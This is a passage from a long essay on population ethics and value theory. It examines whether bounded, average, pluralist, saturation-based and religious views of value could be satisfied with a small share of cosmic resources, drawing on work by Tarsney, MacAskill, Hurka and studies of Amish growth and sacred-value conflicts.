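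The argument that value rises in a straight line with resources on a cosmic scale therefore depends on aliens existing. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that the universe is at least 154 times the size of the part we could reach, and there is no known upper limit. If every region of that size elsewhere holds as many lives as we could ever create in ours, half of our resources give us 50.2% of the gain we could get from all of them. If the universe is infinite, the background population may be infinite too, though it is then unclear what its average wellbeing would be.

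On the average view, whether extra lives are good or bad also depends on aliens. If most of the background is small animals with short and difficult lives, c is near or below zero, and settling galaxies with happy people is a great improvement. If most of it is advanced civilisations whose members are happier than our descendants would be, every happy person we add makes the world worse. A star could therefore have a large positive or large negative value, and no one knows which.

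### Does a ceiling on total wellbeing become a straight line too?

Moorhouse and MacAskill apply a similar argument to bounded total utilitarianism. If the universe contains many civilisations, ours can move it only a short way along the curve, and the curve is nearly straight over that distance. They conclude that a ceiling on the value of the whole universe makes no practical difference.

This conclusion needs an extra assumption about how the curve approaches its ceiling. Suppose other civilisations already have B star systems of happy lives and we add x more. On the curve W/(W + k), where W is the total number of systems and k sets how quickly the curve levels off, our contribution is proportional to x/(x + B + k). This is almost a straight line when B is much larger than x, as Moorhouse and MacAskill say. But on the curve 1 − exp(−W/k), our contribution is

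exp(−B/k) × (1 − exp(−x/k)).

The background only multiplies the whole curve by a constant, so the shape stays the same. If k is 1,000, 4,600 systems still give Eva 99% of what she could achieve, however many aliens there are. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the hyperbolic tangent as its example of a bounded function, and that curve also approaches its ceiling exponentially.

Eva's curve becomes straight only if k is much larger than the number of systems we could add. That might be a natural assumption for someone who thinks the universe as a whole is still far below its ceiling, but not for Eva, who chose k based on her judgment about common-sense utopia. If k is low and there are many aliens, exp(−B/k) is extremely small. With 10²⁴ systems of happy aliens, it is about exp(−10²¹), and nothing humanity does could matter more to her than the slightest competing concern.

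Uncertainty about aliens also matters. Suppose Femi holds the average view and gives a 99% chance to a universe with a million times as many lives as we could ever create, and a 1% chance to a universe whose only other lives are Earth's past vertebrates. We can raise the average much further in the second universe. If he ranks options by their expected average, about 99.99% of the possible gain comes from the 1% chance that we are alone, and in that case one star is enough. Femi should therefore act almost as if the aliens did not exist, which makes him satiable again.

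The answer is different if he uses another rule that Tarsney and Thomas mention, which divides expected total wellbeing by the expected number of lives. The huge alien population then dominates the calculation, and his curve is straight. The curve may bend again if he thinks that similar beings elsewhere reason as he does and regards their decisions as linked to his. If every civilisation decided it was too small to matter and wasted a tenth of its potential, the universe would lose a tenth of its potential, so he couldn't treat the change as small.

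A simpler way to avoid the background is to ignore everything outside our causal future, the region of space and time we can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that we then no longer aim to make the world as a whole better. People who use this rule at different times can also work against each other. In Tarsney and Thomas's example, two agents both hold the average view. The earlier agent must create either a short-lived person with wellbeing 0 or a later person with wellbeing −1. The later agent then creates either three people with wellbeing 5 or one with wellbeing 6, and ignores anyone who has already died.

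If the earlier agent creates the person at 0, the later one ignores that person and chooses the single life at 6, for an overall average of 3. If the earlier agent creates the person at −1, the later one chooses the three lives at 5 to reduce the miserable life's effect on the average, which is then 3.5. So the earlier agent creates the miserable person, although both agents would prefer a world with the person at 0 and the three at 5.

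### A ceiling on the difference humanity makes

A view can also keep the curve bounded by putting the ceiling on the difference humanity makes to the universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare humanity's domain to one bubble among many rising from the ocean floor. On this view, we care about what happens in our bubble, however many others there are. If common-sense utopia takes Eva halfway to the ceiling, a few star systems give her almost everything she wants, regardless of what aliens have done.

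The main problem is that such views can favour an option with worse odds for the universe as a whole. For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that aliens have filled one galaxy with happy lives and a 50% chance that there are no aliens. Eva's ceiling is one galaxy, and below it she values galaxies in proportion to their number. A safe plan adds one galaxy whether or not there are aliens, for a total of one if there are none and two if there are. A risky plan adds 2.1 galaxies if there are no aliens and 0.1 if there are, for a total of 2.1 or 1.1.

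The risky plan is at least as likely as the safe plan to exceed any given total, and only the risky plan can exceed two galaxies. But Eva scores the safe plan at 1 and the risky plan at 0.55, because she counts the 2.1 galaxies as only one. Her view therefore violates stochastic dominance. This is a serious defect in a theory of what makes the universe better, even though it is easy to sympathise with wanting to make a difference oneself.

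### Adding goods and bads jointly or separately

So far, almost everyone in these futures has had a good life. A real civilisation that filled many galaxies would probably contain some very bad things too, and a bounded view needs a rule for combining the two. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish joint aggregation, which subtracts bads from goods and then applies the bounded function to the result, from separate aggregation, which applies the function to each and then adds the results:

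joint: V = v(g − b)

separate: V = v(g) + v(−b)

Suppose one star system of good lives takes us halfway to the ceiling, two take us three quarters of the way, and so on, so that g systems have value v(g) = 1 − 2^(−g). A civilisation fills all 10²² star systems, and b of them contain bad lives instead of good ones. The table compares joint aggregation with two kinds of separate aggregation. In one, disvalue has a floor that mirrors the ceiling. In the other, each system of bad lives subtracts 0.5, however many there are.

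| Bad systems out of 10²² | Joint | Separate, with a lower limit | Separate, with no lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.001 | −4 |
| 1 million | 1 | almost 0 | about −500,000 |

Under separate aggregation, a future can lose half its value because one part in 10²² of it is bad. The same share of world wealth, which Moorhouse and MacAskill put at $400 trillion, would be about four millionths of a cent. They find separate aggregation the more natural rule and conclude that most bounded views are very hard to satisfy after all.

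That conclusion is about how likely a nearly ideal future is if nobody aims for one, not about satiability. A returns curve is based on the best possible use of resources, so it leaves out the bad systems. When goods and bads are aggregated separately, one person can be both satiable and very hard to please. If Eva aggregates them this way, seven well-run star systems give her 99% of what she could ever want, but a single prison planet in another galaxy could still lose her half of it. So she should be happy to give Ben almost all the stars, but only if he can guarantee that nothing terrible will happen there.

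Joint aggregation removes the need for a perfect record, but it has its own problem, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call scale-tipping. If it takes N units of good to balance one unit of bad, then a future with a million galaxies of bad lives and N million galaxies of good ones is exactly as good as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around one star raises that future's value halfway to the ceiling. It seems strange that such a small change in so vast a universe could matter so much.

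Putting a lower limit on disvalue leads to worse results. With separate aggregation and the lower limit in the table, a universe with 20 systems of bad lives is already within a millionth of the worst possible score for bads. Adding a trillion more such systems would lower total value by less than a millionth, while adding the first system of good lives would raise it by 0.5, so doing both would count as a large improvement. With joint aggregation, someone in the same universe should accept a gamble with an even chance of adding a trillion more bad systems and an even chance of adding enough good ones to cancel the original 20.

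Forethought makes the same point with a future called common-sense infernotopia, in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings in excruciating pain. We can let this future happen or use a technology that will either end civilisation painlessly before the suffering begins or make the infernotopia ten times as large. If one ten times as large is ten times as bad, we should use the technology only when the chance of that outcome is below 10%. Forethought finds this threshold fairly plausible, and it implies that disvalue keeps growing with scale. Beckstead and Thomas also doubt that additional years of a bad life become less bad.

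But if value has a low ceiling and no lower limit, even a tiny chance of a terrible future can make humanity's survival bad in expectation. Common-sense utopia gets near the ceiling with one star, while the worst future could use 10²² stars. Forethought calculates that survival is therefore bad in expectation if the chance that someone will fill the affectable universe with suffering is more than about 1 in 10²². For a hell the size of one galaxy, with 10¹¹ stars, the threshold is about 1 in 10¹¹. Eva is easygoing and would be delighted with common-sense utopia, but in practice she could end up with the priorities of someone who puts preventing suffering first. The argument is weaker if aliens would settle the same stars after our extinction and might treat the inhabitants even worse.

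### How low the ceiling has to be

A ceiling on the difference humanity makes limits demand for resources only if humanity can get close to the ceiling. If value follows the curve 1 − exp(−x/k), the share of all 10²² stars needed for 90% of the attainable value depends on k as follows.

| k, in star systems | Share of the stars needed for 90% of attainable value |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
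| 10²⁰ | 2.3% |
| 10²¹ | 23% |
| 10²² | 84% |
| 10²³ or more | about 90%, as on a straight line |

The ceiling could be anywhere from the scale of one star to far beyond the affectable universe. The answer is intermediate only if k is within about a factor of a hundred of what we can reach. That would be a strange coincidence, because the size of the affectable universe depends on how fast space is expanding, which has nothing to do with ethics. So most views of this kind either can be satisfied with a tiny share of the stars or are practically the same as Ben's.

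The usual reason for believing in a ceiling points to a low one. Someone who thinks that common-sense utopia is better than a 10% chance of anything else must set the ceiling at no more than ten times the value of that utopia. Someone who is sure only that it is better than a 0.1% chance of anything else must set it at no more than a thousand times. If the ceiling applies to humanity's own contribution, people with these intuitions are satiable, although their view violates stochastic dominance.

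Views that put a ceiling on the value of the whole universe are satiable if value approaches the ceiling exponentially or if there is little life elsewhere. Average and variable-value views are satiable if we are alone and a single life can't make good use of unlimited resources. With a large alien population, they are close to linear, unless a small chance that we are alone dominates the calculation. The discovery of a distant civilisation can therefore lead someone who was content with the resources of one star to want those of every star, even though their moral theory hasn't changed.

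## Value pluralism

Value pluralists think several things matter in themselves, whereas the views in the last section count only wellbeing. The philosopher Thomas Hurka lists pleasure, knowledge, achievement, virtue and friendship, according to a review of his book *The Best Things in Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Others add beauty or wild nature.

A hedonist values friendship too, but only because it makes people happy. Pluralists reply with cases like Robert Nozick's experience machine, which Hurka (2014) discusses in *Value Theory*. The machine stimulates the brain to produce the pleasure of any activity, so its users could be blissfully happy while holding mostly false beliefs and achieving nothing.

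Regret provides another argument for pluralism. A woman who gives up a place in an orchestra to nurse her father may be sure she chose rightly and still regret losing the music. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) credits Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams with the idea that her regret would be strange if the better option just contained more of the same value. Hurka answers that people who believe in a single value can also have regrets. If you give ten units of pleasure to one person instead of five to another, you can be sorry that the second person got none.

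Extra resources help some goods more than others. Twice as many planets could hold twice as many friendships. The value of knowledge probably grows more slowly, because many writers most value knowledge that explains many other facts, such as a law of physics. There may be few such laws to find, and rediscovering one adds little. There is only one original Earth, and extra resources can't create another. A pluralist's returns curve therefore depends on how the goods combine.

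### Sums, products and fixed proportions

Suppose Gita values knowledge and happy lives, and adds the two together. Using k star systems for research is worth 2,000√k, and each system used for happy lives is worth 1. Research is the better use of the next system until she has devoted a million systems to it. After that, every additional system goes to happy lives. If she had 10²² systems, research would get one in 10¹⁶ of them. Making knowledge a thousand times as important would raise this only to one in 10¹⁰. Economists call preferences like hers quasilinear, because one good has constant returns and the other has diminishing returns.

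The same thing happens when both goods have diminishing returns. If value is 1.5√k + h^0.75, where h is the number of systems of happy lives, the best plan for 10²² stars devotes about 10¹¹ of them, roughly one galaxy's worth, to research. In a weighted sum, the good whose returns diminish most slowly eventually gets nearly all further resources.

When value is a product of two goods, x^a · y^b, the best plan gives x the same share of resources, a/(a + b), however large the total, so neither good's share shrinks toward zero. Total value is proportional to resources raised to the power a + b. Value is therefore concave in resources if a + b is below 1, linear if it equals 1, and convex if it is above 1.

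| a | b | Effect on value of doubling both goods | Effect of doubling x alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | × 1.19² = 1.41 | × 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | × 2 | × 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 1 | × 2.83 | × 1.41 |
| 1 | 1 | × 4 | × 2 |

The last column matters when y is in fixed supply. Suppose y is the wild nature of the original Earth, which is irreplaceable because nobody can recreate its history. Value is then concave in everything else as long as a is below 1. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, losing half of Earth's nature would be as bad as losing three quarters of the stars. Gita would have a strong reason to give away galaxies if that protected Earth, but she would not be satiable, because value would rise with the square root of the number of stars. With a = 0.01, about 0.003% of the stars would be enough for 90% of the value.

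Some goods are useful only in fixed proportions. A town with forty violinists, twenty violists and three cellists can form only three string quartets at a time. If Gita can produce all the goods she needs, she makes them in the right proportions and value grows linearly with her resources. If the supply of one good is fixed, value stops growing once that supply is used up. Suppose she thinks a good life must include regular time in Earth's own wilderness, which has room for ten billion people. The Sun's energy could support billions of times as many, but the extra people could not have what she considers a good life.

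Value can have a ceiling even when goods don't have to be combined in fixed proportions. If value is 2xy/(x + y) and y is fixed at 1, each extra unit of x adds some value, but the total never reaches 2. Nine units of x give 90% of that limit. The two goods can partly replace each other, but more x can't make up for a shortage of y indefinitely.

### Organic unities and balance

The idea that goods can be worth more together than apart is old. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that the value of a whole "bears no regular proportion to the sum of the values of its parts". His example is awareness of a beautiful object, which is very valuable even though the object has little or no value when nobody is aware of it, and awareness of a dull object may also have little value. He called such wholes organic.

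Moore thought that the parts keep their own values when they combine and that the whole has a further value. Jonathan Dancy thinks that the parts themselves change in value. *Two Kinds of Holism about Values* defends Moore's account. But Hurka points out that both accounts can always give the same total, so the choice between them doesn't affect a returns curve.

Derek Parfit suggested that knowledge and pleasure might have little or no value separately, and that what is good for people is to have knowledge while strongly wanting it. A less demanding idea is that a good counts for more when someone has less of it relative to other goods. In *On ‘Hybrid’ Theories of Personal Good*, Hurka (2019) calls this a "balancing" structure. One way to model it is (√k + √p)², where k is the knowledge in a life and p is the pleasure. A life with 1 unit of knowledge and 100 of pleasure has a value of 121.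 Another unit of knowledge adds 9.3, while another unit of pleasure adds only 1.1.

A limit of this approach, Hurka notes, is that a huge amount of one good could still make up for having none of another. In the model, a life with 121 units of pleasure and no knowledge also scores 121.

Ruth Chang goes further and argues that extra pleasure can make a life worse by unbalancing it. Hedden and Muñoz (2024) defend the opposing principle, Strong Pareto: if one option is better than another in some respect and at least as good in every other, it is better overall. They reply to Chang that balance is itself one respect in which a life can be good, so the unbalanced life is worse in that respect. On either account, Gita could forgo the excess pleasure, so her returns curve would flatten instead of falling.

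None of this limits demand if the goods combine within a single life, because a second star can support as many balanced lives as the first. Demand levels off only if additional copies of such a life are less valuable. The same is true if the goods combine within a community. In a comment on MacAskill's replies to critics of *The Saturation View*, a reader suggests that valuable relationships may require people who differ from one another, in which case the smallest thing worth copying is a whole community. Even then, someone could copy an improved Earth over and over, and the reader doesn't find this obviously worse than a more varied universe.

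### Does variety run out?

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by William MacAskill based on joint work with Christian Tarsney, gives a theory of population ethics. It compares a world of very different people who all have excellent lives with an equally large world of identical copies of the best-off person in the first. MacAskill thinks the varied world is better, but most theories of population ethics imply the opposite.

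The argument against variety starts by raising everyone in the varied world to the level of its best-off person. This makes the world better, because it is better for some people and worse for nobody. The resulting world has the same levels of wellbeing as the world of copies. If only those levels matter, the two are equally good, so the world of copies is better than the original varied world.

MacAskill rejects the assumption that only levels of wellbeing matter. He points out that most people, given an extraordinarily long life, would not spend it repeating their best experience, even if they could never get bored. Similarly, Michelangelo's *David* seems more valuable than its thousandth replica.

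On the Saturation View, possible experiences form a map on which similar experiences are close together. Each good experience adds value at its own place on the map and in the area around it. More wellbeing in the same area adds less and less value, up to a limit. The value of a world with only good experiences is the total value across the map. The first few copies of an experience count almost fully, so two identical blissful lives are nearly twice as good as one.

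The map has a maximum total brightness, so value has a ceiling. The resources needed to approach it depend on how many kinds of life there are. Suppose there are a million equally important kinds, and m lives of one kind achieve a share 1 − exp(−m/1000) of what that kind can contribute. About 2.3 billion lives, fewer than the number of people alive today, are then enough to achieve 90% of the maximum. But if lives can differ in 60 independent ways, each with ten possibilities, there are 10⁶⁰ kinds, far more than the 10⁵² lives that Bostrom thinks a civilisation spread across the stars could support. Almost every life could then be the first of its kind, and value would grow almost in proportion to the number of lives.

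Whether variety runs out therefore depends on how different two lives must be for the difference to matter. MacAskill says a different shade of colour in the background is not enough, but in less obvious cases it is hard to know where to draw the line. Forethought suggests treating the map as a mathematical device for getting plausible results, and leaves open whether it could rest on an independent notion of similarity. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* raises this as a criticism.

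The limit on brightness is also controversial. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asks why it should exist when a logarithm would also give diminishing returns. With a logarithm, extra copies would never stop adding value, and the Repugnant Conclusion would return at larger numbers. Another reader objects that an infinite and sufficiently varied universe would already contain every kind of experience infinitely many times, so the whole map would already be fully lit and nothing we do could add to it.

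Elliott Thornley objects that moving from the world of copies to the varied world requires making some people worse off without making anyone better off. MacAskill replies that this objection would rule out any value in art, knowledge or nature beyond what they do for people's wellbeing. Pluralists who value those things for their own sake have already rejected the principle behind the objection.

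### The future as a product of factors

Pluralism can also make a nearly ideal future unlikely. Forethought describes a future full of happy, free clones and another full of happy, diverse drones whose makers engineered them for their work. Each has most of what we might want, but the first lacks diversity and the second lacks freedom. If a future's value is the product of such factors, one low score can make the total low even when the others are high. For example, scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.02.

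In Forethought's model, the value of the future is the product of N independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The average of each factor is ½, so the average of the product is 2^(−N). With five factors, the average is about 0.03, the 75th percentile is 0.034, and the 99.9th percentile is 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures are at least half as good as one at the 99.9th percentile.

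These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. A society wise enough to get one factor right may well get the others right too. If all five factors always had the same score, the average value would be 1/6, more than five times as high. Multiplying the factors is also a strong assumption. If value were the average of the factors instead, its mean would be 0.5 however many factors there were.

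The model describes how well a civilisation uses its resources, while a returns curve shows how much value resources produce when put to their best possible use. Suppose value is f(R) times the five factors, where R is the amount of resources. With the best use, every factor is 1 and the curve is f(R). If f levels off after one star, Gita is satiable, even though an average future would give her only 3% of what she wants. Giving that future another galaxy wouldn't help. We can learn about demand from the model only if one of the factors is scale itself. A future that used one star out of 10²² would then score very low on that factor, however well it did on the rest.

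### One linear good among many

A pluralist who values even one good linearly may not be content with little. Suppose Gita values ten goods and adds up their value. One star's resources can fully provide nine of them. The tenth is happy lives, which she values linearly. Once she has the first nine, she wants every other star for the same reason Ben does. To get 90% of all attainable value from one star, she would have to value the nine goods there, taken together, nine times as much as happy lives around all 10²² stars.

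One way to avoid this is to give some goods absolute priority over others, which philosophers call lexical priority. W. D. Ross held that virtue is better than any amount of pleasure, and Knutsson traces such views at least to Francis Hutcheson in the 18th century. Hurka finds them hard to accept. If virtue has absolute priority over pleasure and pain, a virtuous person in constant agony has an overwhelmingly good life, and would be worse off living in ecstasy with slightly less virtue.

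Absolute priority doesn't remove Gita's demand for stars either. If happy lives rank below her other goods, she still prefers more happy lives whenever the other goods are equal. But she would trade away every distant galaxy for the smallest improvement in a higher good.

James Griffin makes the more moderate claim that a certain amount of one good can be worth more than any amount of another, even if the second good doesn't lose value as it accumulates. These claims are inconsistent on the scale of gambles used for returns curves, because if each happy life adds the same positive amount, enough of them will exceed any finite value. Gita must either put a ceiling on the total value of happy lives or give up continuity, which would leave her without an ordinary returns curve.

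Another reply is that the goods have no common measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Chang with separating two ideas. Goods are incommensurable if no common unit allows precise comparisons, and incomparable if they cannot be ranked. Incommensurable goods can still be ranked, so enough happy lives might still rank above the other goods. If the goods are incomparable, Gita can refuse to say that any number of galaxies would make up for the loss of Earth's forests. But if she could have another galaxy of happy lives without losing anything else, Strong Pareto implies that she should want it. Incomparability therefore limits what she would give up for more stars, but it gives her no reason to refuse them if she loses nothing by accepting.

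Gita could also let the weight of each good depend on what already exists, as Hurka suggests for a single life. Happy lives would count for less as they outnumbered other goods. This reduces her demand only if other goods can't grow as fast as happy lives and happy lives can't replace them. Suppose Earth's nature is fixed at 1 and h is the number of systems of happy lives. If value is (1 + √h)², each added system is worth less than the one before but always more than 1, so 10²² systems are still worth about 10²². If value is √h, they are worth only 10¹¹.

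## Religious and traditional ideals

Many people's ideals for the future come from a religion or an inherited way of life. How far extra resources can advance such an ideal depends on what its followers want, and people of the same faith can want very different things. Christianity alone has examples of four kinds of ideal.

| What followers want | Christian example | What more resources add |
|---|---|---|
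| A community that lives rightly | A Benedictine monastery | Little, once the community has what it needs |
| A duty or rite that people keep | Singing all 150 psalms every week | Nothing, once people can perform it |
| A particular holy place | The Church of the Holy Sepulchre in Jerusalem | Nothing, unless they bring control of that place |
| A message that reaches everyone | The command to make disciples of all nations | More people reached, until nobody is left |

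### Communities and rites

The *Rule of Saint Benedict*, which monks have followed since the sixth century, describes a community with modest wants. A new monk promises stability, which in practice means staying in the same monastery until he dies. The Rule advises that a monastery should, if possible, have its own water, mill, garden and workshops so that monks don't need to go outside. Such a monastery could use more land only if it wanted more monks, and since monks are celibate, it grows only when somebody asks to join.

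The Amish, a Christian group in North America who travel by horse and buggy, live in rural congregations of 20 to 40 households. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* lists their reasons for founding new settlements, including affordable farmland, isolation, being near family, and getting away from church disputes. The list does not include winning converts, and few outsiders join.

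Rites need even less. The Rule has monks sing all the psalms each week, and a richer monastery can't make that any more complete. *What Is Sacred Space?*, a chapter of Ron Hassner's *War on Sacred Grounds* (2009), describes how Sikhs at the Golden Temple in Amritsar sing from their scripture continuously from dawn to sunset. Since the singing already fills the day, more money can't add to it. Resources matter without limit only to someone who wants as many people as possible to perform the rite. That person's returns curve is straight, like Ben's.

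A tradition can also hold that its duties bind only its own members. Jewish law requires far more of Jews than of other people, and rabbinic tradition teaches that righteous gentiles have a share in the world to come, so they don't need to convert. The Talmud tells rabbis to ask a would-be convert why anyone would want to join a persecuted people, and to accept those who persist. Judaism therefore has no general mission to convert the world, although some Jewish groups encourage gentiles to keep a short list of basic laws.

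### Satiable communities that multiply

A community that has everything it wants can still need twice as much land a generation later if its population doubles. The Amish population grew from about 318,000 in 2017 to 421,200 in June 2026. According to Elizabethtown College, Amish parents have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of the children join the church as adults. With exactly five children per couple and 85% retention, every 100 parents would raise about 213 adult members. At that birth rate, retention would have to fall to 40% for growth to stop.

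Elizabethtown College says that the Amish population doubles about every 20 years. Holmes, in *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000*, puts the population at 5,000 in 1900 and 177,910 in 2000, which implies a doubling every 19 years. Growth since 2017 implies 22 years, and growth in the past year alone implies 28. That last figure may not mean much, because the number of congregations rose by 5.5% that year while the estimated population rose by only 2.5%. Donnermeyer (2015), in *Doubling Time and Population Increase of the Amish*, warns that people often cite doubling times without a proper source, and that some estimates use congregations as a stand-in for people. But *How Do I Count Thee?* measured the growth of settlements, households, congregations and ordained men separately, and most of its doubling times were within a few years of 20.

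The Hutterites, who come from the same Anabaptist tradition, own their property in common. When a colony reaches roughly 120 to 150 people, it buys more land and divides in two. Each half then has what the original colony had, and the members of neither want it to be bigger. A colony that starts with 75 people and grows by 3% a year will be ready to divide again after about 23 years.

The table shows how long the Amish could keep growing if nothing changed and everyone else made room for them. It assumes that a household of seven farms 28 hectares, or 4 hectares per person. The United States has about 350 million hectares of farmland, and the world has about 4.8 billion, including pasture. The third row assumes that most families give up farming and live on food from a tenth of a hectare per person.

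| Limit | People it supports | Years left if population doubles every 20 years | Every 22 years | Every 28 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US farmland, 4 hectares each | 88 million | 150 | 170 | 220 |
| World farmland, 4 hectares each | 1.2 billion | 230 | 250 | 320 |
| World farmland, 0.1 hectares each | 48 billion | 340 | 370 | 470 |
| The Sun's entire output, 1 megawatt each | 4 × 10²⁰ | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,400 |

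One megawatt is far more than any Amish person uses today, but if each person used a thousandth of that, the population would reach the last limit only ten doublings later. Settling other stars would not help for long either, because a population that keeps doubling soon outgrows the stars that ships can reach.

This is not a forecast. Hutterite women had about ten children each in the mid-twentieth century and about half as many by the end of the century, while still living communally. The Amish may already be responding to the price of land. According to Elizabethtown College's *Growth of Amish Settlements and Districts, 2017–2026* (2026), the number of congregations rose from 98 to 156 in Missouri and from 9 to 19 in Montana between 2017 and 2026. Ohio's rose from 560 to 719, a much smaller percentage increase.

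Even a limited duty to have children can produce this kind of growth. The Mishnah, a Jewish legal text from about 200 CE, records a dispute about how many children fulfil the command to be fruitful and multiply. The school of Shammai said two sons, and the school of Hillel said a son and a daughter. If boys and girls are equally likely, couples who stop as soon as they have a son and a daughter average three children, and couples who stop at two sons average four. If all the children survive and follow the same rule, the population grows by half in each generation under Hillel's rule and doubles under Shammai's.

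A small area of land can give an Amish father nearly everything he wants for himself. But if he agreed to a permanent border around it, his grandchildren would each have at most half as much land as he does. A deal that suits a growing community has to leave room for its descendants or depend on them having smaller families.

### Missions to everyone

At the end of Matthew's Gospel, Jesus tells his disciples to "make disciples of all nations", a command Christians call the Great Commission. The Qur'an tells believers to invite people to God's way "with wisdom", and Muslims call this invitation da'wa. In Mahayana Buddhism, the bodhisattva vow is a promise to free all beings from suffering, however many there are.

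For a fixed population, a mission's returns rise with resources until everyone has been reached, and then stay flat. If it cost $10 to reach each person, reaching eight billion people would cost $80 billion. Reaching the roughly 130 million people born each year would then cost only $1.3 billion a year. A mission needs more resources as the population grows, but the goal of reaching everyone gives no reason to increase the population.

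How soon the curve levels off depends on what counts as reaching someone. Some evangelical organisations read "nations" as ethnic groups and consider a group reached once a few percent of its members are evangelical Christians, because those members can then spread the message themselves. Someone who wants every individual to believe needs far more resources. Many Muslim jurists treat da'wa as a communal duty, so once enough people are doing it, everyone else is excused. The duty is to convey a message, so a missionary can fulfil it even if the listener says no.

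The bodhisattva vow covers a much larger population because it includes animals and any beings on other planets. It could justify travelling to distant galaxies to help whoever lives there, but not populating empty ones. In traditional Buddhist belief, a birth doesn't create a new being, because whoever is born has lived before. The task of freeing all beings could in principle end if their number is finite. If it is infinite, there will always be more beings to free, and extra resources could keep adding value at the same rate forever.

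Wanting more worshippers is different, because nobody can complete that task. In a hadith (a report of Muhammad's words or deeds) in Abu Dawud's collection, Muhammad tells a man to marry a fertile woman, because Muhammad will take pride in the great number of his own followers. As an aim for the whole future, this would give a returns curve like Ben's, with worshippers in place of happy lives. But some versions of this wish can have a stopping point. Augustine thought that redeemed humans would take the places of the fallen angels in heaven, which suggests a definite number, though he allowed that God might save more. A believer might also care less about numbers than about having one law kept everywhere, in which case most of the value would arrive only when the last place adopts it.

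### Why a holy place is hard to replace

Most places of worship are easy to reproduce. Hassner points out that synagogues, churches, mosques and gurdwaras (Sikh places of worship) all echo an original holy site in their design or in the direction they face. Settlers near another star could build as many as they liked. When a Malaysian Muslim flew to the International Space Station in 2007, religious authorities advised him to pray facing the Kaaba in Mecca if he could, and otherwise facing the Earth or any direction.

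Hassner, following the historian of religion Mircea Eliade, says that believers go to a sacred place to communicate with the divine, to be near a divine presence, and to find meaning in the place's design. The more strongly they believe a site offers these things, the more central it is to their religion. Some Jews believe that God is more likely to answer a prayer at the Western Wall in Jerusalem than one in a synagogue, so an exact copy of the wall could not satisfy them.

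Demand for such a place can exceed its capacity. Every Muslim who is able to must make the pilgrimage to Mecca once in their life. If two billion Muslims each went once in 70 years, Mecca would receive almost 29 million pilgrims a year, but fewer than two million went in 2025. The shortage would be much worse if Muslims populated the galaxy, though most of them would live too far away to be able to go.

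Jews and Muslims have rival claims to the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, which covers about 15 hectares and which Muslims call the Noble Sanctuary. Jews revere it as the site of their ancient Temple, and Muslims as the place from which Muhammad ascended to heaven. *Sacred Space Conflicts* (Kono, 2017) sets out Hassner's three conditions for a site to be indivisible: dividing it would reduce its value, the rivals claim the same place, and nothing else can replace it. Whether a site is indivisible depends on how the parties see it, not on whether it can be physically divided.

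Each side's returns curve is then threshold-shaped, with the threshold at control of the whole site. Both sides are satiable, since 15 hectares would be enough for either, but no increase in the world's total resources can satisfy both, because they want the same site.

Ownership of the site was the main issue negotiators could not resolve at the Camp David peace talks in 2000, according to First Things' *Divided Jerusalem* (2002). The United States and Israel offered the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat more than he had expected on settlements, refugees and borders if he would accept Israeli sovereignty in Jerusalem. This tactic failed, according to Dumper's *Jerusalem and the Illusion of Israeli Sovereignty* (2000). Indivisibility would predict this failure, but Dumper also thinks Israel's concessions on Jerusalem were illusory, so Arafat may simply have received a poor offer.

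### When offers of money make things worse

Experiments can separate these explanations better than a single summit can. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, questioned 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. All of them opposed the compromises in question, and 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and about 80% of the refugees said that no benefit to their people could ever justify accepting them. Those who said this were classed as moral absolutists.

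Each person responded to one of three randomly assigned versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one experiment with students, the basic deal created a Palestinian state in the West Bank and Gaza but gave up Palestinian sovereignty over East Jerusalem. The second added a payment from Israel of $1,000 a year to each Palestinian family for ten years. In the third, Israel would instead declare that it was giving up what it believed was its sacred right to the West Bank. This declaration had no material value, because the basic deal already put the West Bank in the Palestinian state.

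The money made non-absolutists less hostile to the deal but increased anger, disgust and support for violent opposition among absolutists. Absolutist settlers reacted the same way to a deal that gave up 99% of the West Bank, with an extra incentive of $1 billion a year from the United States for a hundred years.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. They roughly halved the odds that absolutist students would feel intense anger and disgust, and the odds that absolutist refugees would feel joy at news of a suicide attack. They did not make people more confident that the deal would work, so greater optimism can't explain the change.

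Adding money made the same deal worse for the absolutists, which doesn't fit any ordinary returns curve. They objected to selling something sacred. They presumably had nothing against money itself and might have welcomed the same sum as an unconditional gift. Ginges and colleagues don't conclude that sacred values have infinite weight, because people do trade one sacred value against another. Someone who offered vast wealth for the Temple Mount might therefore do worse than someone who offered an apology.

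The deals were hypothetical, and people's anger in a survey may not predict how they would vote on a real treaty. But some leaders talked in similar terms. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, said in a 2006 interview that if Israel apologised for what happened to the Palestinians in 1948, the two sides could then talk about the refugees' right of return.

Later studies found the same effect elsewhere, though not always. Ginges and Atran found that Indonesian students at religious schools were less willing to compromise on Islamic law when offered a material incentive, according to Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off*. *Emerging sacred values* (Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues, 2009) found a similar reaction to money among Iranians who regarded their country's nuclear programme as sacred, even though the programme was fairly new. Scientific American gives the sample as only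 75 people.

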